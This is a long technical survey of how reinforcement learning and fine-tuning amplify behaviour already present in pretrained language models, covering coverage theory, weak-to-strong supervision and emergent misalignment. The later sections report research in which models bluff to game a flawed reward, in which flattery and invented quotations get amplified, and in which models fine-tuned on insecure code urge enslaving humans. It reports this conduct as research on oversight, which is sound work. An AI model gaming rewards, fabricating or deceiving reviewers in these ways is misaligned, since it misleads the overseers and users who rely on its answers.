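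The ratio depends on how good the model already is. Suppose it gets each of 50 steps right 98 percent of the time. Only 36 percent of its worked solutions are then free of mistakes. Bare guesses are right half the time, so a reward that checks every step passes worked solutions less often than guesses, and training makes worked solutions rarer. If the reward checks only the final answer, pairs of mistakes cancel, and about 56 percent of worked solutions pass. The odds that the model writes a worked solution rather than a guess then rise by only 13 percent per round. This may be why Tsilivis and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes failed if it began too early, even though the answers grew longer.

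When the researchers corrupted 10 percent of the steps in the pretraining data, the pretrained models' sampled answers looked no better than guesses, but some combinations of algorithm and sampling settings still led to accurate models. This is probably because the correct step was still the most probable one at each point, so a model that favored the most probable steps when sampling made fewer mistakes than its training data contained.

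Pretraining also limits which shortcuts a model can adopt later. In another experiment, some solutions skipped every other step, and the reward penalised long answers. The final model was both accurate and brief only if pretraining had lasted long enough for it to learn the shorter solutions.

### Partly revealed solutions

When a model almost never produces a complete solution, a developer can give it most of one as a hint and shorten the hint as the model improves, as Amani and colleagues did with their chain of 16 parities. If each step succeeds half the time, finding a complete solution without hints takes about 65,000 attempts on average. If the model instead masters the last step before it practises the last two, and so on, it needs only about two attempts to find a solution at each of the 16 stages.

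The AdaBack algorithm adjusts how much of the solution it reveals as a hint for each problem, showing more after poor results and less after good ones. One time in ten it reveals nothing, so that the model also practises without help. An earlier method that trains on a fixed mixture of partial solutions took more than 16,000 training iterations to reach 80 percent of the full reward on the parity task, over 20 times as many as AdaBack needed to learn it.

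The gains on school mathematics were smaller and depended on how unfamiliar the problems were. Replacing ordinary reinforcement learning with AdaBack after supervised training raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36.7 to 43.2 percent on GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, and from 14.4 to 24.5 percent on a version with the numbers written in base 7. The same change slightly lowered a three-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, from 72.7 to 70.7 percent. Models that could already solve nearly all the training problems did not improve.

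*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) uses a puzzle to show that easy problems can sometimes replace the worked solutions that AdaBack relies on. The model sees a starting point and the links of two chains in arbitrary order, and must name the end of the chain that contains the starting point. The reward depends only on the final answer. If enough puzzles start near the end of a chain, a one-layer transformer provably learns to follow the links one by one, and can then solve longer puzzles too. Without these easy puzzles, even exponentially long training leaves the transformer almost unchanged.

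### Multiplication and school mathematics

Tsilivis and colleagues repeated their experiment on multiplication, using the standard written method as the worked solution. With five-digit numbers and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy stayed near zero in pretraining and rose rapidly once reinforcement learning began. A guessed product is right about once in ten billion attempts, so almost every correct answer comes from a worked solution, and the odds of producing one rise far faster than by doubling. The threshold for greedy decoding also differs, at about one half, probably because the first symbol determines which kind of answer follows. With seven-digit numbers and p = 0.1, none of three models learned the written method in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then failed.

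They also tested Llama models, which Meta had already pretrained on general text. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions, 95 percent of which had the reasoning removed. Reinforcement learning quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on complete solutions.

The Llama results are harder to interpret than the parity results because nobody knows how many relevant demonstrations the original pretraining contained. The GSM8K model kept improving beyond that level, and its later solutions looked different from those in the experiment's training data. Some models also improved when the experiment gave them no worked solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the models had already trained heavily on the same material as the harder MATH problems.

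### What a human goal would need

A human goal can become learnable in this way only if the pretraining data already contain demonstrations of the intended behaviour and the reward favours that behaviour over the alternatives.

Many goals probably meet the first condition. Human writing contains plenty of examples of people checking their sources, admitting uncertainty and explaining their reasoning. But it contains no examples of some behaviour that overseers most want, such as reporting that a camera shows a fake diamond when no human could tell.

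The second condition fails if reviewers can't distinguish good behaviour from bad. Suppose a model that writes summaries occasionally reads the papers it cites but usually picks them by title. Reviewers who never open the papers approve both kinds of summary equally often, so the ratio of approval rates is 1 and the odds that the model reads the papers never change.

Random mistakes by reviewers matter much less. If reviewers misjudge 10 percent of answers, worked solutions to parity pass 90 percent of the time and guesses still pass half the time, so the ratio of the two pass rates falls from 2 to 1.8. A model that starts out producing worked solutions one time in a million then needs 23 rounds instead of 19.

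Predictable mistakes by reviewers are more dangerous, because reinforcement learning amplifies whichever behaviour they approve more often, even if it is unwanted. Pretraining data contain examples of flattery and deception as well as honesty. Suppose one answer in a million flatters reviewers so skilfully that they always approve it, while they approve only half of the others. By the same arithmetic, flattery makes up about a third of the model's answers after 19 rounds.

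Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a reward with a predictable flaw. Their models had to say whether a program was correct. Answering "buggy" earned a reward r only if the model gave an input on which the program failed, while answering "correct" earned b without any check. A model could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program "correct" and always earn b. If its attempts to find a failing input succeeded with probability s, honesty earned more on average only when s·r exceeded b. One model began with s = 0.735, so under equal rewards it would earn more by bluffing.

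Across these and similar tasks, no run with s·r above b ended in constant bluffing, while runs with s·r well below b usually did. Some runs just below b recovered because training improved the model's honest attempts before bluffs had replaced them. Raising the reward for honest answers helped only up to a point, and when s·r was three times b, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

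In a related logic task, a linear readout of the model's internal state, fitted before reinforcement learning began, could still recover the right answer after the model had collapsed into bluffing. The reward had changed the model's reports but left intact much of the information about the right answer in its internal state.

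## Reinforcement learning from a base model that rarely gives good answers

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model actually gives, so collecting enough good ones can take a huge number of attempts, as with the rare worked solutions to parity. A learner might do better by searching for good answers instead of waiting for them. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) study this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* and find that, in their model, searching can greatly reduce the feedback needed, but the learner still has to do the sampling.

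Their learner starts with a *base model*, which is a pretrained model before any further training on feedback. The learner can draw answers from the base model and ask for an answer's reward, a number between 0 and R from a human reviewer or an automatic checker. Foster and colleagues count these two kinds of request separately because a reviewer's verdict usually costs far more than a generated answer. The number of answers drawn is also a lower bound on the running time.

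Developers rarely want training to change a model completely, so the learner's score is its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is β times the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving the answer y and π₀(y) is the base model's. The policy (the rule for choosing answers) with the best score has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)·e^(r(y)/β).

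The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the base model gives the good answer one time in a million. If β is 0.05, the multiplier is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the best policy gives the good answer 99.8 percent of the time. If β is 0.1, the stronger penalty reduces the multiplier to about 22,000, and the best policy gives the good answer only about 2 percent of the time.

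### The coverage coefficient

The *coverage coefficient* C is the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, of an answer's probability under the best policy to its probability under the base model. In the example, C is about a million when β is 0.05 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. It cannot exceed e^(R/β). A sampler that keeps some of the base model's answers and discards the rest can imitate one draw from the best policy with about C draws from the base model.

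A learner can only search if it can generalise from one answer to another. Foster and colleagues therefore assume that d numerical features describe each answer and that the learner chooses among *linear softmax policies*, which have the form

π_θ(y) ∝ π₀(y)·e^(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β).

Here φ(y) is the list of the answer's features, θ is a list of d weights, and ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ is the weighted sum of the features, used as a predicted reward. Learning θ is roughly like training only the last layer of a neural network.

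For these policies, the XPO algorithm (Xie et al., 2024) needs only about d²/ε² rewards to get within ε of the best score, however large C is. Simpler methods do much worse. For example, Online DPO, which repeatedly collects rewards on the current model's outputs and retrains on them, can need as many rewards as the smaller of C and e^(R/β).

No algorithm can make a similar saving in samples. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of draws from the model must be at least of the order of

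min(C, e^(R/β)).

For the one-in-a-million answer, the summary version of the result gives a lower bound of a million samples at β = 0.05 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. For R = 1, the formal theorem has e^(1/(2β)) in place of e^(1/β), which lowers the bound to about 22,000 samples at β = 0.05 and 148 at β = 0.1, ignoring a constant factor. The theorem also requires at least 1/β³ features, which is 8,000 at β = 0.05. An algorithm can avoid the bound only by asking for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible answers, which is impossible in practice for text.

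The weaker exponent makes some sense because, at β = 0.1, a learner that ignores the one-in-a-million answer and returns the base model unchanged is still within about 0.002 of the best score. The formal proof uses a good answer with a base probability of e^(−1/(2β)), or one in 148 at β = 0.1. A learner that misses that answer loses about half the maximum reward.

### Why the search can't be avoided

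In the proof, only one of many answers is good. Its features point in an unknown direction, and all other answers have features of zero. Foster and colleagues let the learner pick any weights θ and sample from π_θ with no extra computation, so it can try to guess the direction.

Guessing the hidden direction hardly helps. Weights θ multiply the good answer's probability by less than e unless their overlap with the hidden direction is greater than β. When the number of features d is large, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the chance of an overlap above β is at most about e^(−β²d/2). With d = 8,000 and β = 0.05, this bound is about one in 22,000, so guessing takes as long as waiting for the base model to produce the good answer. The learner can't use feedback to improve its guesses either, because every answer it sees before the good one has the same features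 and the same reward of zero.

In the same example, the learner needs about 22,000 samples but only two rewards, because it sees each answer's features before deciding whether to request a reward. The useless answers all have identical features, so it can request a reward for one, skip the rest, and request another only when an answer has different features.

The general guarantee is less impressive at this size. With 8,000 features and ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is 6.4 billion rewards, far more than the number of samples in the lower bound. If the number of features is kept at 1/β³, the exponential term exceeds d²/ε² only when β falls to around 0.017.

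### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues turn the idea of grading only unfamiliar answers into an algorithm called SpannerSampling. In its first phase, the algorithm draws pairs of answers from the base model and computes the difference between their features. If the pairs already graded cover the direction of that difference well, it skips the new pair. Otherwise, it queries both rewards and adds the pair to its collection, the *spanner*. A space with d dimensions has a limited number of independent directions, so the spanner stops growing after a number of pairs polynomial in d, even if the algorithm draws billions of answers.

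In the second phase, the algorithm fits a reward model to the graded pairs and uses it to filter the base model's answers. It keeps each answer with a probability proportional to the exponential of its predicted reward divided by β, queries the rewards of the answers it keeps, and refits the model. It treats a predicted difference in reward as zero if the spanner contains little information about the corresponding direction. Otherwise, a badly wrong prediction could favour answers that the base model almost never gives, and the filter might have to discard far more than C answers for each one it kept.

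Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs (R²/β)·d²/min(ε, β) rewards. The number of samples is at most C·R²/β² times the square of the number of rewards. Both numbers grow polynomially, and in that sense the dependence on C matches the lower bound. With 100 features, R = 1, ε = β = 0.05 and C = 10⁶, these formulas give four million rewards and about 6 × 10²¹ samples. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the factors other than C can be reduced.

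Most of this extra work is sampling, but some of it remains after training, because the final policy also filters the base model and needs about C draws for each answer. If reviewers compare answers instead of scoring them, the number of comparisons needed also rises by a factor of e^R, which is about 2.7 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 10. This happens because reviewers who nearly always prefer the better answer reveal little about how much better it is.

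### Exploring by changing the weights

Developers more often explore by changing the model's weights and then grading what the changed model writes. Foster and colleagues call a method *proper* if every answer it grades comes from a policy in the class. Online DPO and XPO are proper, but SpannerSampling isn't, because its filter produces policies outside the class. Foster and colleagues prove, under an assumption about 3-SAT, that no proper method can both use only polynomially many rewards and run in time polynomial in d and e^(1/β). SpannerSampling does both. XPO uses few rewards, so it can't always run efficiently.

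The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. The goal of the puzzle is to set true-or-false variables so that as many conditions as possible are satisfied, where each condition requires k of the variables to take particular values. Each answer corresponds to one condition, except for a blank answer that the base model gives almost every time. The weights θ represent a setting of the variables. A policy in the class gives non-blank answers noticeably often only if its weights satisfy a good share of the conditions, so a proper learner must roughly solve the puzzle before it gets an informative answer. A learner that samples the base model directly gets one after about e^(1/β) draws.

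The theorem as written assumes the randomised form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which extends the hypothesis to algorithms that toss coins. That form is now false too, because Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm is deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is a randomised one that doesn't use its coin tosses.

That doesn't make the theorem's conclusion false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out about consequences of the hypothesis in general. The theorem still holds under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT has no randomised quasi-polynomial algorithm, because an efficient proper method would lead to one. Quasi-polynomial time means 2 to some fixed power of log n, and the new algorithms are far slower than that. For a million variables and a third power, it is about 2^(8,000) steps, whereas the bound for the new algorithms is close to 2^(1,000,000),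 ignoring constants. Computational Complexity notes that they don't get close even to 2^(n^o(1)), a weaker target than quasi-polynomial time.

The theorem is a reason to use filtering as well as retraining. It doesn't limit what a developer can do with a base model, because the developer can explore with policies outside the class.

### Searching one step at a time

The coverage coefficient of a long answer can be very large even when every step is easy to find. Suppose an answer has 50 steps, and at each one the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to make the right choice. The ratio for the whole answer is then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. The work required by a second algorithm from Foster and colleagues depends on the largest ratio at a single step, which here is 2. The algorithm starts from partial answers, works backwards from the last step, and learns which continuations are promising.

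This resembles AdaBack's use of partly revealed solutions, except that the partial answers come from the base model, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. But the algorithm needs a stronger assumption about the features, namely that the best choice at each step follows a linear softmax rule.

This is a strong assumption, as the example of a 50-bit password shows. If the base model guesses bits at random, the right password has a ratio of 2 at each step, yet anyone who learns only whether a complete guess is right will need about 10¹⁵ guesses. The assumption can hold here only if the features already distinguish correct beginnings of the password from incorrect ones. A pretrained model may well have such features for proofs and computer programs, since people can often tell that a half-finished proof is making progress. It is less clear whether it has them for the judgments that overseers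 find hardest.

### When pretraining gives good coverage

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), without directly aiming for coverage. Its loss measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies when this training produces a model that covers good answers, and why the loss is a poor guide to whether it has.

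A *coverage profile* can replace the worst-case ratio. For a number N, the profile is the share of the desired policy's answers that the model gives at least N times less often than that policy does. It provably determines the success of *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N answers from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. With about N draws, the shortfall compared with the desired policy is roughly the coverage profile at N.

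The prediction loss is an average, so it can be low even when a model has a few disastrous omissions. Suppose 1 percent of the summaries in the pretraining data are careful ones, written by people who opened the papers they cited. Model A makes careful summaries 485 million times too rare but gets all the others right. Its loss, added up over a whole summary, is about 0.19 above the minimum. Model B gives every summary 60 percent of its correct probability and puts the other 40 percent on gibberish, for a loss of about 0.51 above the minimum. Model A has the lower loss, but 1,000 draws from it will almost certainly include no careful summaries, while 1,000 draws from model B will include about six.

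Estimates based on the loss are also too pessimistic for long answers. Chen and colleagues show that an N of about e^(K/ε) is enough to keep the shortfall of best-of-N within ε, where K is the excess loss over the whole answer. If the excess is 0.01 per token and an answer has 1,000 tokens, then K is 10, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 10⁴³ draws. K can grow in proportion to the answer's length even in a model with a single parameter.

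A model can have good coverage even when its expected loss is infinite. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 2,000, and a model trains on 1,000 documents. There is a 61 percent chance that none of them contains the fact. In that case, a model that copies the observed frequencies gives the fact zero probability, so its expected loss is infinite. Yet the model covers all but 0.05 percent of documents.

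Chen and colleagues prove a similar, much more general result, which they call the coverage principle. When a model fits its training data as well as possible, its coverage improves with more data faster than its loss does, and without the loss's dependence on answer length. The improvement is faster still for large N. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the excess loss at the end of training grew in proportion to answer length, while the coverage profile didn't change.

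In those experiments, the loss fell steadily throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse, so the last version of the model wasn't always the best one to start reinforcement learning from. Selecting a version through a tournament, which compared saved versions directly, gave better best-of-N results than selecting the one with the lowest excess loss. Ordinary gradient training also fell short in theory because its coverage guarantee depended on length, but rescaling the gradients removed that dependence.

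The principle assumes that some model in the class matches the data, and that the data contain good answers reasonably often. If 10 percent of the data are good answers, the fraction of good answers a model misses can be up to ten times the fraction of the data it misses. If a behaviour makes up a millionth of the data, a model could cover 99.9999 percent of the data and still miss that behaviour entirely. Good average coverage is therefore reassuring about ordinary helpfulness, but it is weak evidence that a model covers conduct people almost never describe in writing.

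### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning can only amplify what the base model already does, the base model should produce the same results when sampled often enough. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained on automatically checkable rewards, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. It concluded that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. It also found that training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve, because the trained model no longer found some correct solutions that the base model had occasionally found.

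Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 5 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent. Its average pass@1 is 3 percent, and its average pass@256 is about 96 percent. Suppose training then raises its success on A to 90 percent but eliminates the approach that worked on B, so that it never solves B. Its average pass@1 is now 45 percent, and its average pass@256 is 50 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user can run 256 attempts and recognise a correct one.

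A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Many training methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If a group has 16 answers and they all fail, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from that group. At a success rate of one in a million, only about one such group in 62,500 contains a success.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a different training procedure can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The procedure first uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then gives the model a teacher's guidance on those problems and harder ones, and finally uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek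 families.

This reply is less of a contradiction than its title suggests. Like the worked solutions for parity, the teacher improves the model's coverage by supplying the new reasoning, which reinforcement learning then amplifies. The lower bound covers learners that have only the model's samples and rewards, so it doesn't apply to this procedure. The reply does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a narrow range.

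Pass@k is also an imprecise measure of what a base model can do. In a contest where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a pass@256 of 23 percent, so a base model's score at large k may include a lot of luck. Pass@k can understate ability too. A method that the base model uses successfully once in 10,000 attempts has a pass@256 of only 2.5 percent. If training on millions of answers makes that method routine, it will look like a new ability, although under the theory it is amplification.

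The distinction between amplifying what a base model can already do and teaching it something new matters less for long tasks. A model can combine familiar steps into a result that it would almost never have produced in one attempt, just as a 50-step answer can have a ratio of 10¹⁵ when each step has a ratio of 2. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Its training data can't have contained the solution, because nobody had solved the problem. This doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, but it does mean that the steps can already be present in the base model without limiting the results much. The evidence so far favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies existing abilities, and gives little reason to think that this amplification is weak.

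### Good coverage of the wrong answers

In all of these results, a good answer is one that earns a high reward. Foster and colleagues define the reward as whatever the feedback source returns, and C measures how well the base model covers the policy that is best under that reward. If the reward is higher for answers that serve a proxy goal, good coverage helps the learner find a policy that serves the proxy.

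Suppose the base model writes a careful summary once in 10,000 attempts, and reviewers give it 0.9. Once in a million attempts, it writes a summary with impressive but invented quotations, and reviewers give that a 1. All its other summaries get 0. At β = 0.05, the best policy writes careful summaries 93 percent of the time and summaries with invented quotations 7 percent of the time. Invented quotations earn a higher reward, but the base model writes careful summaries 100 times as often, and at this β the difference in frequency outweighs the difference in reward. At β = 0.01, the best policy invents quotations more than 99 percent of the time.

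In general, the proxy becomes more likely than the intended behaviour when its reward advantage, divided by β, exceeds the natural logarithm of the ratio of the intended behaviour's base probability to the proxy's. Here the advantage is 0.1 and the ratio is 100, so this happens when β falls below about 0.022. A developer who lowers β to make a base model's rare good answers more likely also gives more weight to any errors in the reward.

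A slow search gives some accidental protection against the invented quotations. A learner that has everything it writes graded may need about a million rewards before it first produces them, and training might end before then. SpannerSampling would detect their unusual features and have them graded as soon as they appeared, which would help if the reviewers caught the fabrication and do harm if they didn't.

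## Fine-tuning pretrained models on weak or narrow supervision

If reviewers approve both careful summaries and summaries with invented quotations, the base model's existing habits help determine which kind becomes more common after training. Experiments on real language models show that this influence can be strong. In some, a model learned the right task from labels full of mistakes. In others, a few thousand bad examples from one subject changed how a model answered questions about other subjects. Most of these experiments used *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a pretrained model on a small set of examples.

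### How few numbers fine-tuning has to change

Developers can fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of parameters on a few thousand labelled sentences, although a bound that counted every parameter would demand billions. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, looked for the reason by restricting how the parameters could move. They set

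θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained parameters, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random rule that spreads those d numbers over all the parameters. Training could adjust only z. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest d that reaches 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning.

Adjusting about 200 numbers was enough to teach RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 were enough for a similar task with questions. The smaller BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030. This count is called the task's intrinsic dimension. For six tasks, it fell steadily as a RoBERTa model was pretrained from scratch, even though pretraining never used those tasks' labels. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers.

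Anyone who has the pretrained model can store the fine-tuned one as d numbers and a random seed that regenerates P. For the sentence task, this takes less than a kilobyte. Because the description is short, a bound like the Occam bound applies. Aghajanyan and colleagues show that with m examples, the gap between training error and true error shrinks in proportion to √(d/m), regardless of how many parameters the model has.

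This explains part of the success of fine-tuning. At 32 bits each, 774 numbers take about 25,000 bits. With the question task's 363,000 examples, the Occam bound then limits the gap to about 15 percentage points. The same guarantee for 300 million freely adjustable parameters would take about 150 billion examples. But the sentence task has only about 3,700 examples, and with 200 numbers the bound allows a gap of nearly 80 points, which is useless for yes-or-no answers. Guaranteeing a gap of at most ten points would require describing all 200 numbers in about 100 bits, or half a bit each.

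The bound also covers only models trained within the random subspace, and Aghajanyan and colleagues did not prove that ordinary training stays near such a subspace. The description leaves out the pretrained parameters, so needing few samples depends on having a prior that is expensive to train.

Small changes can also alter a model's general conduct. A *rank-one adapter* changes a matrix of weights by adding the product of one column and one row of numbers. For a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix, it has 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), nine such adapters were enough to make a 14-billion-parameter model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

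### Learning from a weaker teacher

People who oversee very capable AI systems will sometimes give them wrong labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by letting a small model stand in for the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, then used its predictions on new examples as labels for a larger pretrained model. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for its performance. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

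(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student scores 75 percent, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Effect of the most successful change |
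|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20 percent even with very weak teachers, and often over 50 percent for the largest students | Rewarding confident predictions raised the median from about 25 to nearly 80 percent for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, but sometimes over 40 percent when teacher and student were close in size | Training a chain of gradually larger models helped, especially for the largest students |
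| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10 percent, and almost never above 20 percent | First training the student on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added about 10 to 20 points |

Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but they gained least on reward modeling, the task closest to human oversight. If the teacher's accuracy were 60 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, a student that recovered a tenth of the gap would reach only 62 percent. Burns and colleagues leave open why students did so much worse on reward modeling than on the language tasks. One possible reason is that pretraining data contain many examples of tasks like judging sentiment and fewer clues to what ChatGPT's reviewers prefer.

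The confidence method rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. It therefore helps only if the student's pretrained tendencies are better than the teacher's labels, and on some tasks it made results worse.

Another experiment suggests that the weak labels mainly made existing knowledge easier to use. A simple linear readout of the pretrained model's internal state, fitted to correct labels, was right 72 percent of the time on a selection of language tasks. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels before fitting the readout to correct ones raised its accuracy to 78 percent. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82 percent.

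### When a student can outdo its teacher

With unlimited weak labels, plain training would eventually make the student copy its teacher perfectly and recover none of the gap. To recover any of it, the student has to learn the task before it learns the teacher's mistakes.

Suppose the teacher is right 80 percent of the time. The student can explain the labels as the real task plus random mistakes, or it can add a description of exactly which mistakes this teacher makes. The added description saves about 0.72 bits per label because it makes the mistakes predictable. If the description is 1,000 bits long, the simpler explanation remains shorter overall for about 1,400 labels. If the student already has a good model of the teacher and needs only 20 more bits to refer to it, imitating the teacher becomes the shorter explanation after 28 labels. If the mistakes are random, no such description exists,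 and extra labels only help.

The experiments are consistent with this account. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment recovered about 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, but the researchers could identify that moment only by checking against correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

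*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount by which they disagree. For squared error, each possible rule can be treated as a point, and the rules the student can learn as a convex region (one with no dents) that contains the right rule. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher. Because the region is convex, the teacher's squared error is at least the student's squared error plus the squared distance between them. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the squared distance is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

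A student that can reproduce every label ends up matching the teacher, so its guaranteed gain over the teacher is zero. The gain therefore comes from the student being unable or unlikely to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. The paper also concludes that the teacher must be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and that the student should not be trained for too long.

Models pretrained on human writing are far better at predicting people's mistakes than small models' mistakes, so human mistakes may be closer to the 20-bit case than the 1,000-bit one, which is worrying for human oversight. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and add that many of the language tasks had probably appeared in some form in their student models' pretraining data. Both could make their results too optimistic.

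### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Pretrained models sometimes generalize from bad examples instead of treating them as noise. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a program that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also wrote that AI systems should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions.

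The researchers first reported this effect, which they call *emergent misalignment*, in February 2025. On a selected set of questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, and the original model never did. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Betley and colleagues also tried three other sets of examples: secure code, compliance with harmful requests, and the same insecure programs paired with requests for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. None of these produced similar misalignment. They infer that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code itself.

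A calculation shows how intent could matter so much. Suppose a well-meaning assistant leaves security flaws in 5 percent of its programs and a malicious one in 80 percent. Each insecure program multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 16, so five such programs outweigh initial odds of a million to one against. If the user asked for insecure code, both assistants would supply it, so the examples would leave the odds unchanged.

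A harmless assistant with one bad coding habit would write the same programs as a malicious assistant. No number of examples can distinguish the two, so which one a model learns depends on its prior. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites Soligo and others (2026), who argue that models learn the broad solution, malicious behavior in general, because gradient training finds it more easily than the single coding habit.

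A stated harmless purpose greatly reduces the misalignment caused by training on insecure code but may not remove it, so the harmless-request comparison is less clear-cut than it first appeared. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, put the test questions in prompts that resembled the training requests by mentioning a class and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 models trained on requested insecure code then gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time, while those trained on secure code gave almost none. For GPT-4o, the rate after training on requested insecure code was only 0.3 percent.

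Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the exact rates depend on a small set of questions, the AI model that judges the answers, and the chosen thresholds, and that the tests can confuse misalignment with lost ability. Across eight models and 13 sets of training examples, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. The difference between 20 and 50 percent is therefore less informative than the difference between the insecure-code models and their controls.

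### Where the bad behaviour comes from

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to separate GPT-4o's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary web text. Strengthening it in the original model produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

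Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so it could hardly have taught the model a whole new character. They conclude that the training probably drew on something already in the model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a more general version of this idea, the *persona selection model* of Marks and others (2026). In this account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them as the assistant.

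Other experiments tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's internal state before the model saw any bad examples. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4 percent without fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

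It is harder to show which pretraining texts are responsible for emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the misalignment features of four open models. Many of these pages were stories about villains or accounts of domination. But the models' training data is undisclosed, so the search used a substitute, and it shows only a correlation.

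Fine-tuning on those human-written pages also did not produce coherent misalignment. When GPT-4o-mini wrote questions and answers inspired by the same pages, fine-tuning on them produced misalignment rates of up to about 10 percent, compared with about 4 percent in the same model when the questions and answers were inspired by random pages. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the synthetic answers may link a character from pretraining to the role of assistant. It is unclear whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written style matters more.

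Researchers get stronger evidence about causes when they control pretraining. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial world in which every task had a normal and a "misaligned" version. When pretraining included more of the misaligned version, misalignment from fine-tuning on one bad task spread further. The ratio of misalignment on other tasks to misalignment on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a reward-hacking experiment in which extra documents broke the model's association between reward hacking and bad conduct, and emergent misalignment disappeared.

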